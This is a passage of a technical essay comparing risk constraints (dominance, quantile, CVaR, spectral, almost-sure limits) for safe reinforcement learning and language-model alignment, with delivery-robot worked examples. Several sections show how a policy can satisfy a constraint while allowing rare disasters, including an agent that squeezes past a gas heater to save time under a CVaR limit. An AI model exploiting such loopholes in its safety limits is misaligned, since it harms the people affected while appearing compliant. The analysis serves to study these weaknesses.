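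The policy in the last row burns down a building, at a cost of 10,000,000, on one trip in ten billion. Its violation ratio is slightly lower than D's, so any ε that admits D also admits this policy. An area multiplies the size of an excess by its probability, as a mean does, so an extra dollar with probability 0.001 counts the same as 10 million extra dollars with probability one in ten billion. The almost-dominance test therefore permits disasters of any size if they are rare enough, which is the weakness dominance was meant to remove.

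How readily the rule accepts rare disasters depends on ε. Leshno and Levy proved that the condition is equivalent to agreement among all judges for whom the most important dollar matters at most 1/ε − 1 times as much as the least important one. As ε approaches zero, this group grows to include nearly everyone, and the rule approaches ordinary first-order dominance. As ε approaches 0.5, only judges who count every dollar equally remain, and the rule becomes a comparison of means. With an ε of 0.1, the permitted factor is 9, so the rule excludes a judge who thinks a dollar of fire damage is ten times as bad as a dollar of scuffed floor. It would then accept a fire on one trip in ten million.

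Leshno and Levy wanted to explain why advisers recommend more shares to people who save for longer, even though shares never strictly dominate bonds. In their example, the violation ratio fell from 0.095 after one period to less than a millionth after 50. They treated the choice of ε as subjective and suggested finding it by experiment, improving one gamble until, say, 95 per cent of people chose it. This method is reasonable for describing what most investors want, but less suitable for setting a safety limit, because the people left out may be those who take disasters most seriously.

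Their second-order version was wrong. *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* (Tzeng, Huang and Shih, 2013) gives two gambles for which the original formula produces a violation ratio of 0.2, although a person whose utility function meets the conditions for that ratio prefers the supposedly worse gamble. The corrected definition measures the areas between the curves that define second-order dominance, which for costs are the excess curves, and also requires the policy's mean to be no worse. It gives a ratio of 0.375 for the same gambles.

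The corrected version is much stricter about large disasters. Against benchmark A, D has a violation ratio of about 0.00001. A fire that costs 10,000,000 reaches the same ratio at a probability of about one in a hundred quadrillion, compared with one in ten billion under the first-order version. Integrating the excess gives a disaster a weight that grows with the square of its size, much as variance does, but the corrected version still sets no upper limit on damage.

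Later work excludes other judges from the comparison. *Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers* leaves out judges who are extremely averse to risk, whom earlier versions did not fully exclude. This makes more pairs comparable, but the excluded judges are the ones most likely to object to a rare disaster. *The Family of Alpha,[a,b] Stochastic Orders* (2019) instead requires agreement only from judges who are sufficiently averse to risk, which leaves out those closest to caring only about the mean.

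A designer who wants to accept D can instead use a looser benchmark that costs 10 on 99 per cent of trips and 20 on the rest. D first-order dominates that benchmark, so it also passes the second-order test. A policy that burns down a building, however rarely, still fails. Both methods allow D's extra dollar, but the looser benchmark limits how large an accident can be, whereas ε does not.

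## Limits on quantiles, tail averages and the worst case

A designer can limit one number that describes the bad end of the cost distribution instead of drawing a benchmark curve. The usual choices are a quantile, the average cost of the worst episodes and the highest possible cost. Such a limit is easier to state than a comparison of curves, but policies with very different disasters can have the same number.

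### Quantile limits and chance limits

Banks call a quantile of their losses the value at risk, a term that Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) use in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*. The example policies have these quantiles:

| Quantile | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.995 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 11 |
| 0.9999995 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 11 |

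A limit of 5 on the 0.9-quantile would reject the robot that scuffs the floor but accept the ones that break windows (policy B) and burn down buildings (policy C). The same limit on the 0.995-quantile would also reject B, but C's quantile stays at zero until the level passes 0.999999. Costs beyond the chosen quantile have no effect on it, so the fire could be a thousand times as large and C would still score zero in the first three rows.

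A chance limit sets a cost t and caps the probability of exceeding it:

P(C > t) ≤ δ

This is a quantile limit in another form, as Hong, Hu and Zhang (2014) note in *CVaR Approximation to VaR-Constrained Programs*. Allowing a cost above 10 on at most 1 per cent of trips is the same as requiring the 0.99-quantile to be at most 10. All four example policies meet that requirement. Lowering δ to 0.001 excludes B but admits C.

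Chance limits also create a bad incentive within a trip. Once the robot has done more than 10 dollars' worth of damage, the trip counts as one violation no matter how much more damage follows. If hurrying earns more reward, the robot then has no reason to slow down. This is tolerable only if things cannot get meaningfully worse beyond the threshold t, for example because t marks a person's death.

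The probability of exceeding t is a mean, so algorithms for expected-cost limits can also handle a chance limit if the agent's state includes the damage done so far. Chemingui and colleagues use this construction in their proofs.

Quantiles have another defect, which matters for fleets. The talk abstract *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* points out that the value at risk of two investments together can exceed the sum of their separate values. Under Policy B, for example, the 0.99-quantile of one robot's damage is zero, because 99 per cent of trips do no damage. If two robots follow B independently, the probability that at least one of them breaks a window is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 per cent, so the 0.99-quantile of their total damage is 1,000, even though each robot alone would meet a limit of zero. The same abstract adds that quantiles are hard to optimise when they are calculated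 from a finite set of scenarios, because an algorithm can get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best.

### The average of the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, so it includes the costs beyond the quantile. It is also called mean shortfall or tail VaR.

At the 0.9 level, CVaR is the average cost of the worst tenth of trips. For policy B, these are the 1 per cent that cost 1,000 and another 9 per cent that cost nothing, so the CVaR is 100. CVaR is often described as the average cost of the episodes that reach the quantile, which is correct when costs vary continuously but not for B. B's 0.9-quantile is zero, so every trip reaches it and the average is the ordinary mean, 10. Averaging only the trips that cost more than the quantile gives 1,000. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for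 general loss distributions*, worked out the theory for distributions with jumps like this, which arise whenever costs come from a finite sample.

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula avoids the difficulty:

CVaR at level α = the minimum over η of { η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / α }

CVaR at level α is the minimum, over all thresholds η, of η plus the expected excess of cost over η divided by α. This follows from dividing the inequality that links CVaR to second-order dominance by α, and the minimum occurs when η is the quantile. For policy B at level 0.1, setting η to 0 gives 10/0.1 = 100, setting it to 10 gives 10 + 9.9/0.1 = 109, and setting it to 1,000 gives 1,000. The minimum is at η = 0, so the CVaR is 100.

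The formula is useful in training because it doesn't require knowing the quantile in advance. A policy meets a CVaR limit of d if the expression is at most d for some η, so an algorithm can adjust η and the policy together. For a fixed η, the limit is an ordinary expected-cost limit on the excess over η.

| Level α | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 1.1 |
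| 0.01 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11 |
| 0.000001 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 11 |

A CVaR limit of 10 at level 0.1 accepts A and D and rejects B and C. A limit of 10 on the mean accepts all four, and requiring dominance over A rejects D. CVaR at level α is never lower than the corresponding quantile, so a CVaR limit guarantees the same limit on the quantile. The title of Hong and colleagues' paper refers to this use of CVaR in place of a quantile limit.

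When costs are never negative, a CVaR limit gives a stronger version of Markov's inequality. For any t above d,

P(C ≥ t) ≤ α × d / t

If more than a fraction α of episodes cost t or more, the CVaR would be at least t and would break the limit. So when the limit holds, all episodes that cost t or more fall within the worst fraction α, and they contribute at least t × P(C ≥ t) / α to the average cost of that fraction.

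Under a limit on the mean, holding a fire that costs 10,000,000 to one trip in a billion required a budget of 0.01, which ruled out A and D. A CVaR limit of 11 at level 0.001 holds the fire to 1.1 trips in a billion and accepts both. Designers can therefore keep fires this rare without banning scuffed floors. However, the average is harder to estimate because it uses only the worst one in a thousand episodes.

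### Averaging within the tail

Policies B and C both have a CVaR of 100 at level 0.1, because each has a mean of 10 that comes entirely from the worst tenth of trips, and 10 divided by 0.1 is 100. CVaR is an average over that worst tenth, so within it a large, rare disaster can replace a smaller, more common one, just as it can under a limit on the mean.

For any distribution, applying a mean-preserving spread to the costs of the worst fraction α of episodes leaves the CVaR unchanged, provided none of those costs falls below the quantile where the tail begins. The same episodes still make up the worst fraction, and their average is the same. The spread from B to C meets this condition at level 0.1 because the quantile is zero and no cost falls below zero. It fails the condition at level 0.001, because every trip in B's worst thousandth costs 1,000 and the spread reduces most of those costs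 to zero. The milder trips then drop out of the tail, and the CVaR rises from 1,000 to 10,000.

An agent can exploit this. Suppose something blocks the robot's path on one trip in a hundred. The robot can force its way through, which always breaks a window, or squeeze past a gas heater, which burns down the building one time in 10,000 and otherwise does no harm. The first choice gives policy B and the second gives policy C. A CVaR limit of 100 at level 0.1 permits both, so the robot will squeeze past the heater if that saves it a second.

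A smaller α excludes C but still permits rarer disasters. For example, a fire with probability one in ten billion has a CVaR of 1 at level 0.001. Limiting CVaR at every level at once amounts to imposing second-order dominance, which again requires a benchmark.

### Weighting episodes by rank

Between one level and all levels, a designer can combine several in a single number. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of all the quantiles:

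ρ(C) = ∫ w(u) q(u) du, for u from 0 to 1

Here q(u) is the u-quantile and w(u) is its weight. The weights are never negative, average 1, and never fall as u rises, so a worse episode always counts at least as much as a better one. Any such measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels. The table gives four choices of weights:

| Weights | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere (the mean) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.01 |
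| 10 on the worst tenth, 0 elsewhere (CVaR at level 0.1) | 10 | 100 | 100 | 1.1 |
| Half the mean plus half the CVaR at level 0.001 | 10 | 505 | 5,005 | 6.0 |
| 1 / (2√(1 − u)) | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1.3 |

The last two choices rank C as worse than B. A spectral measure weights episodes by rank, so the worst thousandth of episodes gets the same weight whether their costs are 11 or 10,000,000. A disutility function instead makes an episode count more because its cost is larger.

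If the weights never exceed some number M, the measure is at most M times the mean for non-negative costs, so a limit on it permits a disaster of any size that is rare enough. The largest weight in the third row is 500.5, so a limit using those weights is about as strict towards very rare disasters as a limit on the mean that is 500 times smaller. The weights in the last row grow without bound as u approaches 1. Under those weights, a policy with cost s with probability p, and zero cost otherwise, scores s√p. With a limit of 10, the permitted probability is 100/s², about the same as under a variance limit of 100.

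Writers on risk often recommend CVaR because it is coherent, which means it has four properties. Raising costs never lowers the risk, adding a fixed cost raises the risk by that amount, doubling every cost doubles the risk, and the risk of two activities together is never more than the sum of their risks. Quantiles lack the last property, as the two robots show. At level 0.01, one robot that follows B has a CVaR of 1,000, and two independent ones together have a CVaR of 1,010, which is less than the sum of 2,000. Someone who approves robots one at a time can therefore add up their CVaR limits and know that the fleet's CVaR stays within the total. However, the mean is also coherent, so coherence alone does not exclude rare disasters.

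### A limit on every episode

The strictest option is to require that no episode costs more than d. Researchers usually write this as an almost-sure limit, where "almost surely" means with probability 1:

P(C ≤ d) = 1

Under a worst-case limit, only policy A passes with a budget of 10, and D also passes with a budget of 11. B would need a budget of 1,000, and C would need 10,000,000. Of the single-number limits discussed here, only this one sets a maximum for the damage.

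A policy that depends only on the robot's position and surroundings cannot enforce such a limit efficiently. With a budget of 25 unsafe steps, crossing a danger zone may be fine for a robot that has used none of them and forbidden for one that has used 24. The remedy is to track the remaining budget, z. It starts at d, and each step's cost reduces it:

z at the next step = z now − cost of this step

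Wachi and colleagues set out the result behind this method. The total cost of an episode stays within d exactly when no step's cost exceeds the budget remaining at that point. A limit on the whole episode thus becomes a limit on each step, and the step limit shrinks as costs accumulate. The equivalence fails if costs can be negative, as in the example of the car that refuels.

Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds z to the agent's observations. The next state, including z, then depends only on the current state and action, so ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms apply. Simmer, a related method from the same year, changes the budget gradually during training.

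A solution exists only if the agent always has an action whose worst possible cost fits within z and that leaves it another such action at the next step. An agent that controls its own costs can often meet this condition. For example, a purchasing agent can refuse any payment larger than its remaining balance. But a delivery robot on a public street cannot rule out a child running into its path, so an almost-sure ban on collisions would at best let it stay in the depot. Wachi and colleagues note that almost-sure constraints usually achieve more safety but less reward.

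A language model cannot meet an almost-sure limit that forbids harmful responses unless the sampling procedure removes tokens or a separate filter blocks responses. The model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its final layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. Every harmful response up to the maximum length therefore has some probability, however small.

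### Robots trained to avoid overruns

The tail of a cost distribution is hard to estimate during training because the policy keeps changing and each update has few complete episodes to use, only 16 on the Safety-Gymnasium goal tasks. SteinGate, the method of Chemingui and colleagues, therefore compares the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution that the designer considers acceptable, rather than estimating the tail directly.

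It first divides each episode's cost by the budget and clips the result at 1. The reference specifies what share of episodes should cost nothing, what share may reach 1, and how the rest should be distributed in between. The algorithm then calculates

U = expected risk under the reference + λ × discrepancy from the reference

The risk is a function that rises with the clipped cost, such as a smooth approximation to the probability of a violation. The discrepancy grows if too many episodes reach a cost of 1, too few have zero cost, or the costs in between do not follow the reference distribution. The algorithm checks those intermediate costs with the kernelized Stein discrepancy, a statistic that compares a sample with a known distribution without first estimating the distribution the sample came from. The next update aims to increase reward if U is within a threshold; otherwise it reduces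 cost and ignores reward. Here λ sets how cautious the test is, whereas in the Lagrangian it sets the weight on cost.

Chemingui and colleagues trained each method with six random seeds and a budget of 25. The table gives the share of episodes within budget during the last fifth of training and the average reward of those episodes. EVO models the extreme tail of the cost distribution.

| Method | PointGoal1: within budget | PointGoal1: reward | PointCircle1: within budget | PointCircle1: reward |
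|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.8% | 19.2 | 77.5% | 47.2 |
| EVO | 98.8% | 3.7 | 99.0% | 44.3 |
| Sauté RL | 56.3% | 14.3 | 99.2% | 41.3 |
| Simmer | 85.8% | 12.3 | 91.5% | 40.8 |
| SteinGate | 98.7% | 9.8 | 99.2% | 46.2 |

Sauté RL is designed to keep every episode within budget, but on PointGoal1 nearly half of its episodes exceeded it. Including an almost-sure limit in the problem statement does not guarantee that the trained network will satisfy it. On the same task, SteinGate kept almost all episodes within budget and earned more than twice EVO's reward, though half of CPO's. This is encouraging, since none of the policies on which Tetteh and Fleming ran their full test on PointGoal1 was tail-safe.

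The two results use different measures, however. The table shows how often overruns occur but not how large they are. An episode's cost can reach 1,000, so a policy with 98.7 per cent of episodes within 25 could still have an average cost of about 150 in the worst tenth of its episodes.

Clipping makes SteinGate's test close to a chance limit, so it too can miss rare disasters. With a budget of 10, policy A reaches the clipping point on every trip and gets the worst possible score, while C has zero cost on all but one trip in a million and gets almost the best. Small batches add to the problem, because a batch of 16 trips under policy B has an 85 per cent chance of containing no broken window. When a batch has no violations and its estimated risk is below the reference's, the algorithm ignores the discrepancy and relies on that estimate, so most batches from B would lead it to optimise for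 more reward.

Unlike first-order dominance, SteinGate's test can also penalise improvements. Intermediate costs that are lower than the reference's can raise U because they don't match the reference. Chemingui and colleagues accept this and suggest loosening the reference if the algorithm keeps switching to cost reduction. On PointGoal1, a reference concentrated on very low costs led to a more cautious policy with less reward.

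### Tail limits for language models

*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a risk measure at each token instead of once to the whole response. Nested risk measures like this are computed backwards from the end of the response, replacing the possible continuations at each step with a single risk value. This suits training because the value at one step depends only on the values at the next, but the result can differ greatly from the CVaR of the total cost.

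Suppose a response has a cost of 100 if two fair coins both land tails, and zero otherwise. Its CVaR at level 0.5 is 50, because half of the worst half of cases have a cost of 100. In nested CVaR, the branch after a first tails gets the value 100, because the worst half of its cases have that cost. The worst half of first tosses leads to that branch, so the whole response also gets 100. With 20 coins that must all land tails, the nested value is still 100, although the probability of that cost is below one in a million. Over a long response, nested CVaR can therefore come close to a worst-case measure, and the level 0.5 no longer refers to the worst half of responses.

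Zhang and colleagues also try entropic risk, which is (1/μ) ln E[exp(μC)] for a chosen μ above zero. It weights costs exponentially, so it separates B and C sharply. With μ = 0.001, A scores 10, B about 17 and C nearly 10 million. Nesting doesn't change its value for a total cost. However, it depends heavily on the unit of cost, and language models' cost scores have no natural unit.

The model is trained first for helpfulness and then for safety. In both stages it learns from pairs of responses, and the second stage pushes it towards the safer response in each pair. The training loss applies the risk measure to how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the previous stage. The method therefore penalises extreme changes in the model directly and affects the tail of harm only indirectly.

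The reported results fit that description. On 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, with the language model DeepSeek-R1 as judge, harmlessness scores varied less than under Safe RLHF or SACPO, an earlier two-stage method without a risk measure. Zhang and colleagues also used R-Judge, a benchmark of 569 interactions, to test how well models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct recognised unsafe behaviour while under attack from injected instructions:

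| Training | Unsafe interactions flagged | Safe interactions cleared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 40% |
| SACPO | 83% | 23% |
| Stepwise, with CVaR | 81% | 49% |
| Stepwise, with entropic risk | 91% | 31% |

The CVaR version flagged nearly as many unsafe interactions as SACPO, with far fewer false alarms. This is a useful improvement in judgement, but the result does not measure how harmful the model's own worst responses are, and 83 prompts are too few to reveal a rare harmful response.

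Wang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Expectations*, work with quantiles of reward, so the dangerous tail is the low one. Their method, quantile-guided alignment, lets a developer choose how much to improve particular quantiles, for one or more measures of quality, and modifies the reward in RLHF to enforce those targets. In tests on conversation and code generation, they report better results in the targeted tails with overall performance maintained. Setting targets at several quantiles fixes several points on the distribution, which moves the method towards a first-order limit. Below the lowest target, however, responses can be arbitrarily bad. For example, targets for the worst 10 per cent and the worst 1 per cent do not limit how bad a response can be if it occurs once in a million conversations.

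Tail limits can also apply to a finished model. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calibrates a model without access to its internal workings. Automated scorers are cheaper than human raters but may disagree with them about which responses are toxic, so the method adjusts for the difference. It can control, with high confidence, any risk measure that is a weighted average of quantiles. These measures include CVaR and the spectral measures, but also single quantiles, so protection against rare disasters still depends on which weights the developer picks.

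## Planning and training under dominance constraints

A dominance constraint imposes a condition at every level of cost, so there are infinitely many. An algorithm needs a finite number of conditions, preferably linear ones, and a way to trade them off against reward. Exact methods exist for environments small enough to write down in full. The newer methods for training language models only approximate the constraint.

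### How a benchmark sets the price of damage

Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2004), in *Optimization with stochastic dominance constraints*, studied a decision-maker who wants the best expected result but may choose only options whose outcomes dominate a given benchmark. Like an expected-cost limit, this constraint can be replaced by a penalty in the objective. An expected-cost limit has one multiplier, λ, which penalizes every unit of cost equally. Second-order dominance sets a separate condition for each cost level η, so each level has its own multiplier, which penalizes any cost above that level. Added together, these penalties form a convex, non-decreasing disutility function of cost, the same kind of function that defines the order. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński showed this for gains, where the function is a concave, non-decreasing utility.

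Suppose that a delivery robot can make each trip at one of three speeds:

| Speed | Reward | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 2 | 10 |
| Fast | 6 | 40 |

The benchmark costs 0 with probability 0.6, 20 with probability 0.3 and 40 with probability 0.1, so its mean is 10. If the robot may choose its speed at random, these are the best policies under three different limits:

| Limit | Slow | Medium | Fast | Expected reward | Charge for damage |
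|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of at most 10 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 2.25 | 0.125 per dollar |
| Second-order dominance | 30% | 60% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.10 per dollar up to 20, 0.15 per dollar beyond |
| First-order dominance | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.8 | 1 for any damage, 4 more for damage above 20 |

In each row, every speed the robot uses is worth exactly 1 after the charge, so the robot has no reason to change the mixture. Under the limit on the mean, it makes a quarter of its trips at full speed, because fast trips earn the most reward per dollar of damage. Second-order dominance allows fast trips only 10 per cent of the time and charges 50 per cent more for each dollar above 20 than for each dollar below.

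First-order dominance is equivalent to limiting the probability of exceeding each level, so its multipliers are fixed penalties for exceeding a level, however large the excess. In *Optimization Under First Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, Dentcheva and Ruszczyński show that these penalties form a non-decreasing step function. In the example, the robot receives a penalty of 1 for doing any damage and a further 4 if the damage exceeds 20.

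Evans and Verlander wanted regulators to choose a disutility function directly. With a dominance constraint, the designer chooses a benchmark instead, and the calculation produces the disutility function. The resulting attitude to risk depends on the task as well as the benchmark. For example, if a fast trip earned 4.5 instead of 6, the best policy under second-order dominance would make every trip at medium speed. The condition at level 20 would no longer affect the choice, and every dollar of damage would carry the same charge. A designer can look at the charges after planning and tighten the benchmark if the charge for severe damage seems too low.

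In *Inverse stochastic dominance constraints and rank dependent expected utility theory*, Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2004) rewrite second-order dominance as a comparison of Lorenz curves, which add up outcomes in order from the worst. The multipliers then weight each outcome by its rank instead of its size, as a spectral risk measure does. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński report that this version is practical to compute when all outcomes are equally likely, as they are in a sample of test episodes.

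### Making the first-order constraint convex

Optimisation is much easier when the set of permitted options is convex, meaning that any average of two permitted options is also permitted. *Convexification of Stochastic Ordering* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2004) gives a simple example in which first-order dominance lacks this property. Restated in terms of costs, the benchmark costs 0 if a coin lands heads and 20 if it lands tails. An option with the same costs meets the constraint, and so does one with the two costs swapped, because its distribution is the same. The average of these two options always costs 10. It fails the first-order test because it always costs more than 5, while the benchmark does so only half the time, but it does second-order dominate the benchmark.

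The main result is that this holds in general. The options that second-order dominate the benchmark are exactly the options that first-order dominate it, all averages of those options, and the limits of such averages.

When the outcomes are equally likely, the proof rearranges the benchmark's costs among them. Every rearrangement has the same distribution as the benchmark, so it passes the first-order test. Classical theorems on rearrangements then show that if an option second-order dominates the benchmark, some weighted average of these rearrangements costs at least as much as the option in every outcome. For example, if the benchmark costs 0, 0 and 30 in three equally likely outcomes, a guaranteed cost of 10 is the average of the three possible rearrangements.

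The proof relies on swapping costs between outcomes without changing the distribution. Suppose there are only two outcomes, and the benchmark costs 20 in one, with probability 1/3, and 0 in the other, with probability 2/3. Swapping these costs changes the distribution because the probabilities differ. A guaranteed cost of 6.67 second-order dominates this benchmark but is not an average of options that pass the first-order test. Splitting the likelier outcome into two equally likely ones restores the result, which also holds whenever every event with positive probability can be split into less likely ones.

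Replacing a first-order dominance constraint with its convex version therefore gives a second-order constraint. *Relaxations of linear programming problems with first order stochastic dominance constraints* (2006) describes an exact formulation and two convex approximations for linear problems. The exact formulation needs variables that can only be 0 or 1, which generally makes a problem much harder to solve. Both approximations use second-order dominance. The substitution matters when harm has a threshold, because a policy can second-order dominate the benchmark and still cause a death more often than the benchmark does.

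Averaging outcomes makes sense for an investor, who can put half the money into each of two funds. An agent more often mixes policies by choosing one at random, which averages the probabilities of their outcomes. If neither policy exceeds a cost of t more often than the benchmark, a random choice between them doesn't either. First-order dominance is therefore convex under this kind of mixing, and the three-speed problem is an ordinary linear program under either order.

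### One linear condition for each cost level

Haskell and Jain extended this approach to Markov decision processes, where the agent makes a long series of decisions. Their program solves for the occupation measure x(s, a), the long-run share of steps on which the agent is in state s and takes action a. For a reward r, a cost c and a benchmark Y with finitely many possible costs, the program is:

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

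subject to Σ x(s, a) max(c(s, a) − η, 0) ≤ E[max(Y − η, 0)] for every possible cost η of the benchmark

The sums run over all state-action pairs. The shares must be non-negative and add up to 1, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it. For a given η, the excess max(c(s, a) − η, 0) is a fixed number for each state and action, so every condition is linear in x. A benchmark with 50 possible costs adds only 50 conditions to the program. The solution also gives the policy. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the total share of time spent in s.

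The multipliers again form a disutility function, v. The best policy is the one that would be optimal if each step's reward were r(s, a) − v(c(s, a)). An expected-cost limit adjusts the reward in the same way, but subtracts λc(s, a) instead of v(c(s, a)).

Haskell and Jain point out that linear programming also works without a policy that satisfies every constraint with room to spare. Methods that replace constraints with weighted penalties often require one. No such policy exists here, because at the benchmark's highest cost the permitted excess is zero and a policy's excess cannot be negative.

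### Costs per step and costs per episode

In this program, c(s, a) is the cost of a single step. Haskell and Jain compare the benchmark with the distribution of costs across steps, which can hide how those costs are spread across episodes. Suppose that two policies each run for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, and that each unsafe step costs 1:

| | One violation in every episode | 1,000 violations in a single episode |
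|---|---|---|
| Share of steps with a violation | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Expected excess per step over η, for η from 0 to 1 | 0.001 × (1 − η) | 0.001 × (1 − η) |
| Mean cost of an episode | 1 | 1 |
| Highest cost of an episode | 1 | 1,000 |

The linear program treats these policies as identical, even though the episode costs in the right-hand column are a mean-preserving spread of those in the left-hand column. Second-order dominance should exclude such a spread.

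When every step costs either 0 or 1, as in Safety Gym's danger zones, the share of unsafe steps determines the whole distribution of step costs. A dominance constraint then only caps that share, so the program is no stricter than an expected-cost limit.

A dominance constraint on step costs is more useful when the harm happens in a single step. If policy B makes trips of 1,000 steps and breaks the window in one of them, one step in 100,000 has a cost of 1,000. A benchmark whose step costs never exceed 10 would exclude both this policy and, for the same reason, policy C with its fire.

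Haskell and Jain's version with discounting has the same limitation, because it calculates the excess at each step and then adds up the excesses. In their portfolio example, an investor minimises trading costs while keeping the return in each period in line with a benchmark such as a market index. Apart from discounting, ten consecutive bad years count the same as ten bad years scattered over a century.

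The aim was to find risk constraints that fit into linear programs, which helps explain the choice of step costs. The paper notes that earlier work on limiting the CVaR of total cost had argued that linear programming did not apply, and had used an iterative algorithm instead.

Adding the cost so far to the agent's state removes the limitation. *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* (2016) rounds this running total to a fixed set of values. The occupation measure of the final states then gives the probability of each total. The probability that an episode's total exceeds t and the total's expected excess over η are both weighted sums of these probabilities. A linear program can therefore impose first- or second-order dominance on whole episodes, up to rounding error.

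The drawback is the size of the program. In episodes of 1,000 steps that each add a cost of 0 or 1, the running total has 1,001 possible values, so the number of states can grow about a thousandfold. If damage could range from $1 to $10 million, the designer would have to round it coarsely.

### Training a language model against a reference

Linear programs are impractical for language models because every possible partial response is a separate state. *Beyond Expectations: Learning with Stochastic Dominance Made Practical* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why machine learning has made little use of dominance. Dominance leaves many pairs of options unranked, so it cannot serve as a general objective. It also requires comparing options at a continuous range of levels, and there was no efficient way to do this.

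Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), the method of Chittepu and colleagues, replaces these comparisons with a single number. Let q_new(u) be the u-quantile of cost under the model in training, and q_ref(u) the same quantile under a reference model, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The constraint is:

G = ∫ max(q_ref(u) − q_new(u), 0) du ≥ κ, for u from 0 to 1

G adds up the improvements over all the quantiles, and κ is the improvement the designer requires. A designer who cares more about the tail can multiply the improvement at each quantile by a weight w(u). For CVaR at level 0.1, the weight is 10 for the worst tenth of responses and 0 for the rest.

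To make G usable in training, Chittepu and colleagues treat it as an optimal transport problem, which seeks the way to rearrange one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. Moving a unit of probability from a cost of x under the new model to a cost of y under the reference incurs a penalty of max(y − x, 0). Pairing the two distributions by rank minimizes the total penalty, and that minimum is G.

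The optimal plan can change abruptly when one cost changes slightly, which makes it hard to calculate how to adjust the model. RAD therefore adds a small incentive to spread each cost over several partners. The adjusted problem has only one solution, which changes smoothly as the costs change. Sinkhorn iteration finds this solution by writing the plan as a table and rescaling the rows and columns in turn until their totals match the two distributions.

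During training, the model generates two responses to each prompt and a cost model scores them. The scores from many prompts give the current cost quantiles. Each response receives a bonus on top of its ordinary reward. With equal weights and ignoring smoothing, the bonus is λ times the share of quantiles that are lower than the reference's and at least as high as the response's own cost. A lower-cost response is at or below more of these quantiles, so its bonus is larger.

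### A constraint that counts only improvements

Because G ignores deteriorations, a model can pass the test without dominating the reference, and the weights on the tail do not prevent this. In an example that does not appear in the paper, the reference always costs 20, and the new model costs 2,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0:

| | Equal weights | Weights on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
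| Sum of improvements (G) | 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 | 10 × 0.09 × 20 = 18 |
| Sum of deteriorations | 0.01 × 1,980 = 19.8 | 10 × 0.01 × 1,980 = 198 |
| Risk under the reference | Mean of 20 | CVaR of 20 |
| Risk under the new model | Mean of 20 | CVaR of 200 |

The threshold in the paper's experiments is 10, so the new model passes both versions, even though its mean cost is no lower than the reference's and its CVaR is ten times as high. If the disaster cost 2,000,000 instead of 2,000, the mean cost would rise to 20,000, but both scores would stay the same.

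With equal weights, the constraint is looser than a limit on the mean. The reduction in mean cost equals the improvements minus the deteriorations, so a model whose mean cost is at least 10 below the reference's must have improvements of at least 10 and therefore passes RAD's test. But a model can also pass RAD's test without lowering the mean at all, as the example shows.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the same subtraction gives the change in risk for any choice of weights. Their guarantee that risk will fall by at least κ therefore holds "provided reverse violations vanish", meaning that no weighted quantile gets worse. They also state that these violations shrink during training, "typically approaching zero near convergence".

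The deteriorations may have vanished in the paper's experiments, but the constraint does little to cause this. In the example with equal weights, a response that costs 5 and one that costs 2,000 both earn no bonus, so the bonus discourages them equally. Since 19.8 is already above the threshold of 10, λ falls towards zero and the bonus disappears. The paper's comparisons report improvements minus deteriorations, so they do not show whether the deteriorations vanished.

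A constraint closer to the definition of dominance would limit the deteriorations directly:

∫ max(q_new(u) − q_ref(u), 0) du ≤ ε

When ε is zero, this is exactly first-order dominance. *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* (2026) describes a related rule that limits the deteriorations to a fraction γ of the improvements. In the example with equal weights, the deteriorations and improvements have equal sums, so the new model fails for every γ below 1. The paper also notes that a measure of how far one distribution falls short of dominating another does not by itself define an ordering. Like other forms of almost stochastic dominance, a limit with ε or γ above zero still permits a large disaster if it is rare enough.

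### Results on a model with 3 billion parameters

Chittepu and colleagues tested seven sets of weights on Qwen2.5-3B. The reward and cost models were trained on BeaverTails, a collection of human judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness. The reference model's mean cost was about zero, so they gave Safe RLHF a mean-cost limit of −10 to match RAD's required improvement of 10.

They then compared each RAD model with Safe RLHF. They used the cost model to classify responses to BeaverTails test prompts as safe or unsafe, and used its scores to check whether each version had lowered the risk measure it targets. For HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that neither method had trained on, the language model GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three training runs. Safe RLHF's share of safe responses was 93 per cent.

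| Weights | Safe responses | Reduction in targeted risk compared with Safe RLHF | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92 ± 5% | 7.9 ± 11.2 | 38.0 ± 6.9% | 39.8 ± 8.4% |
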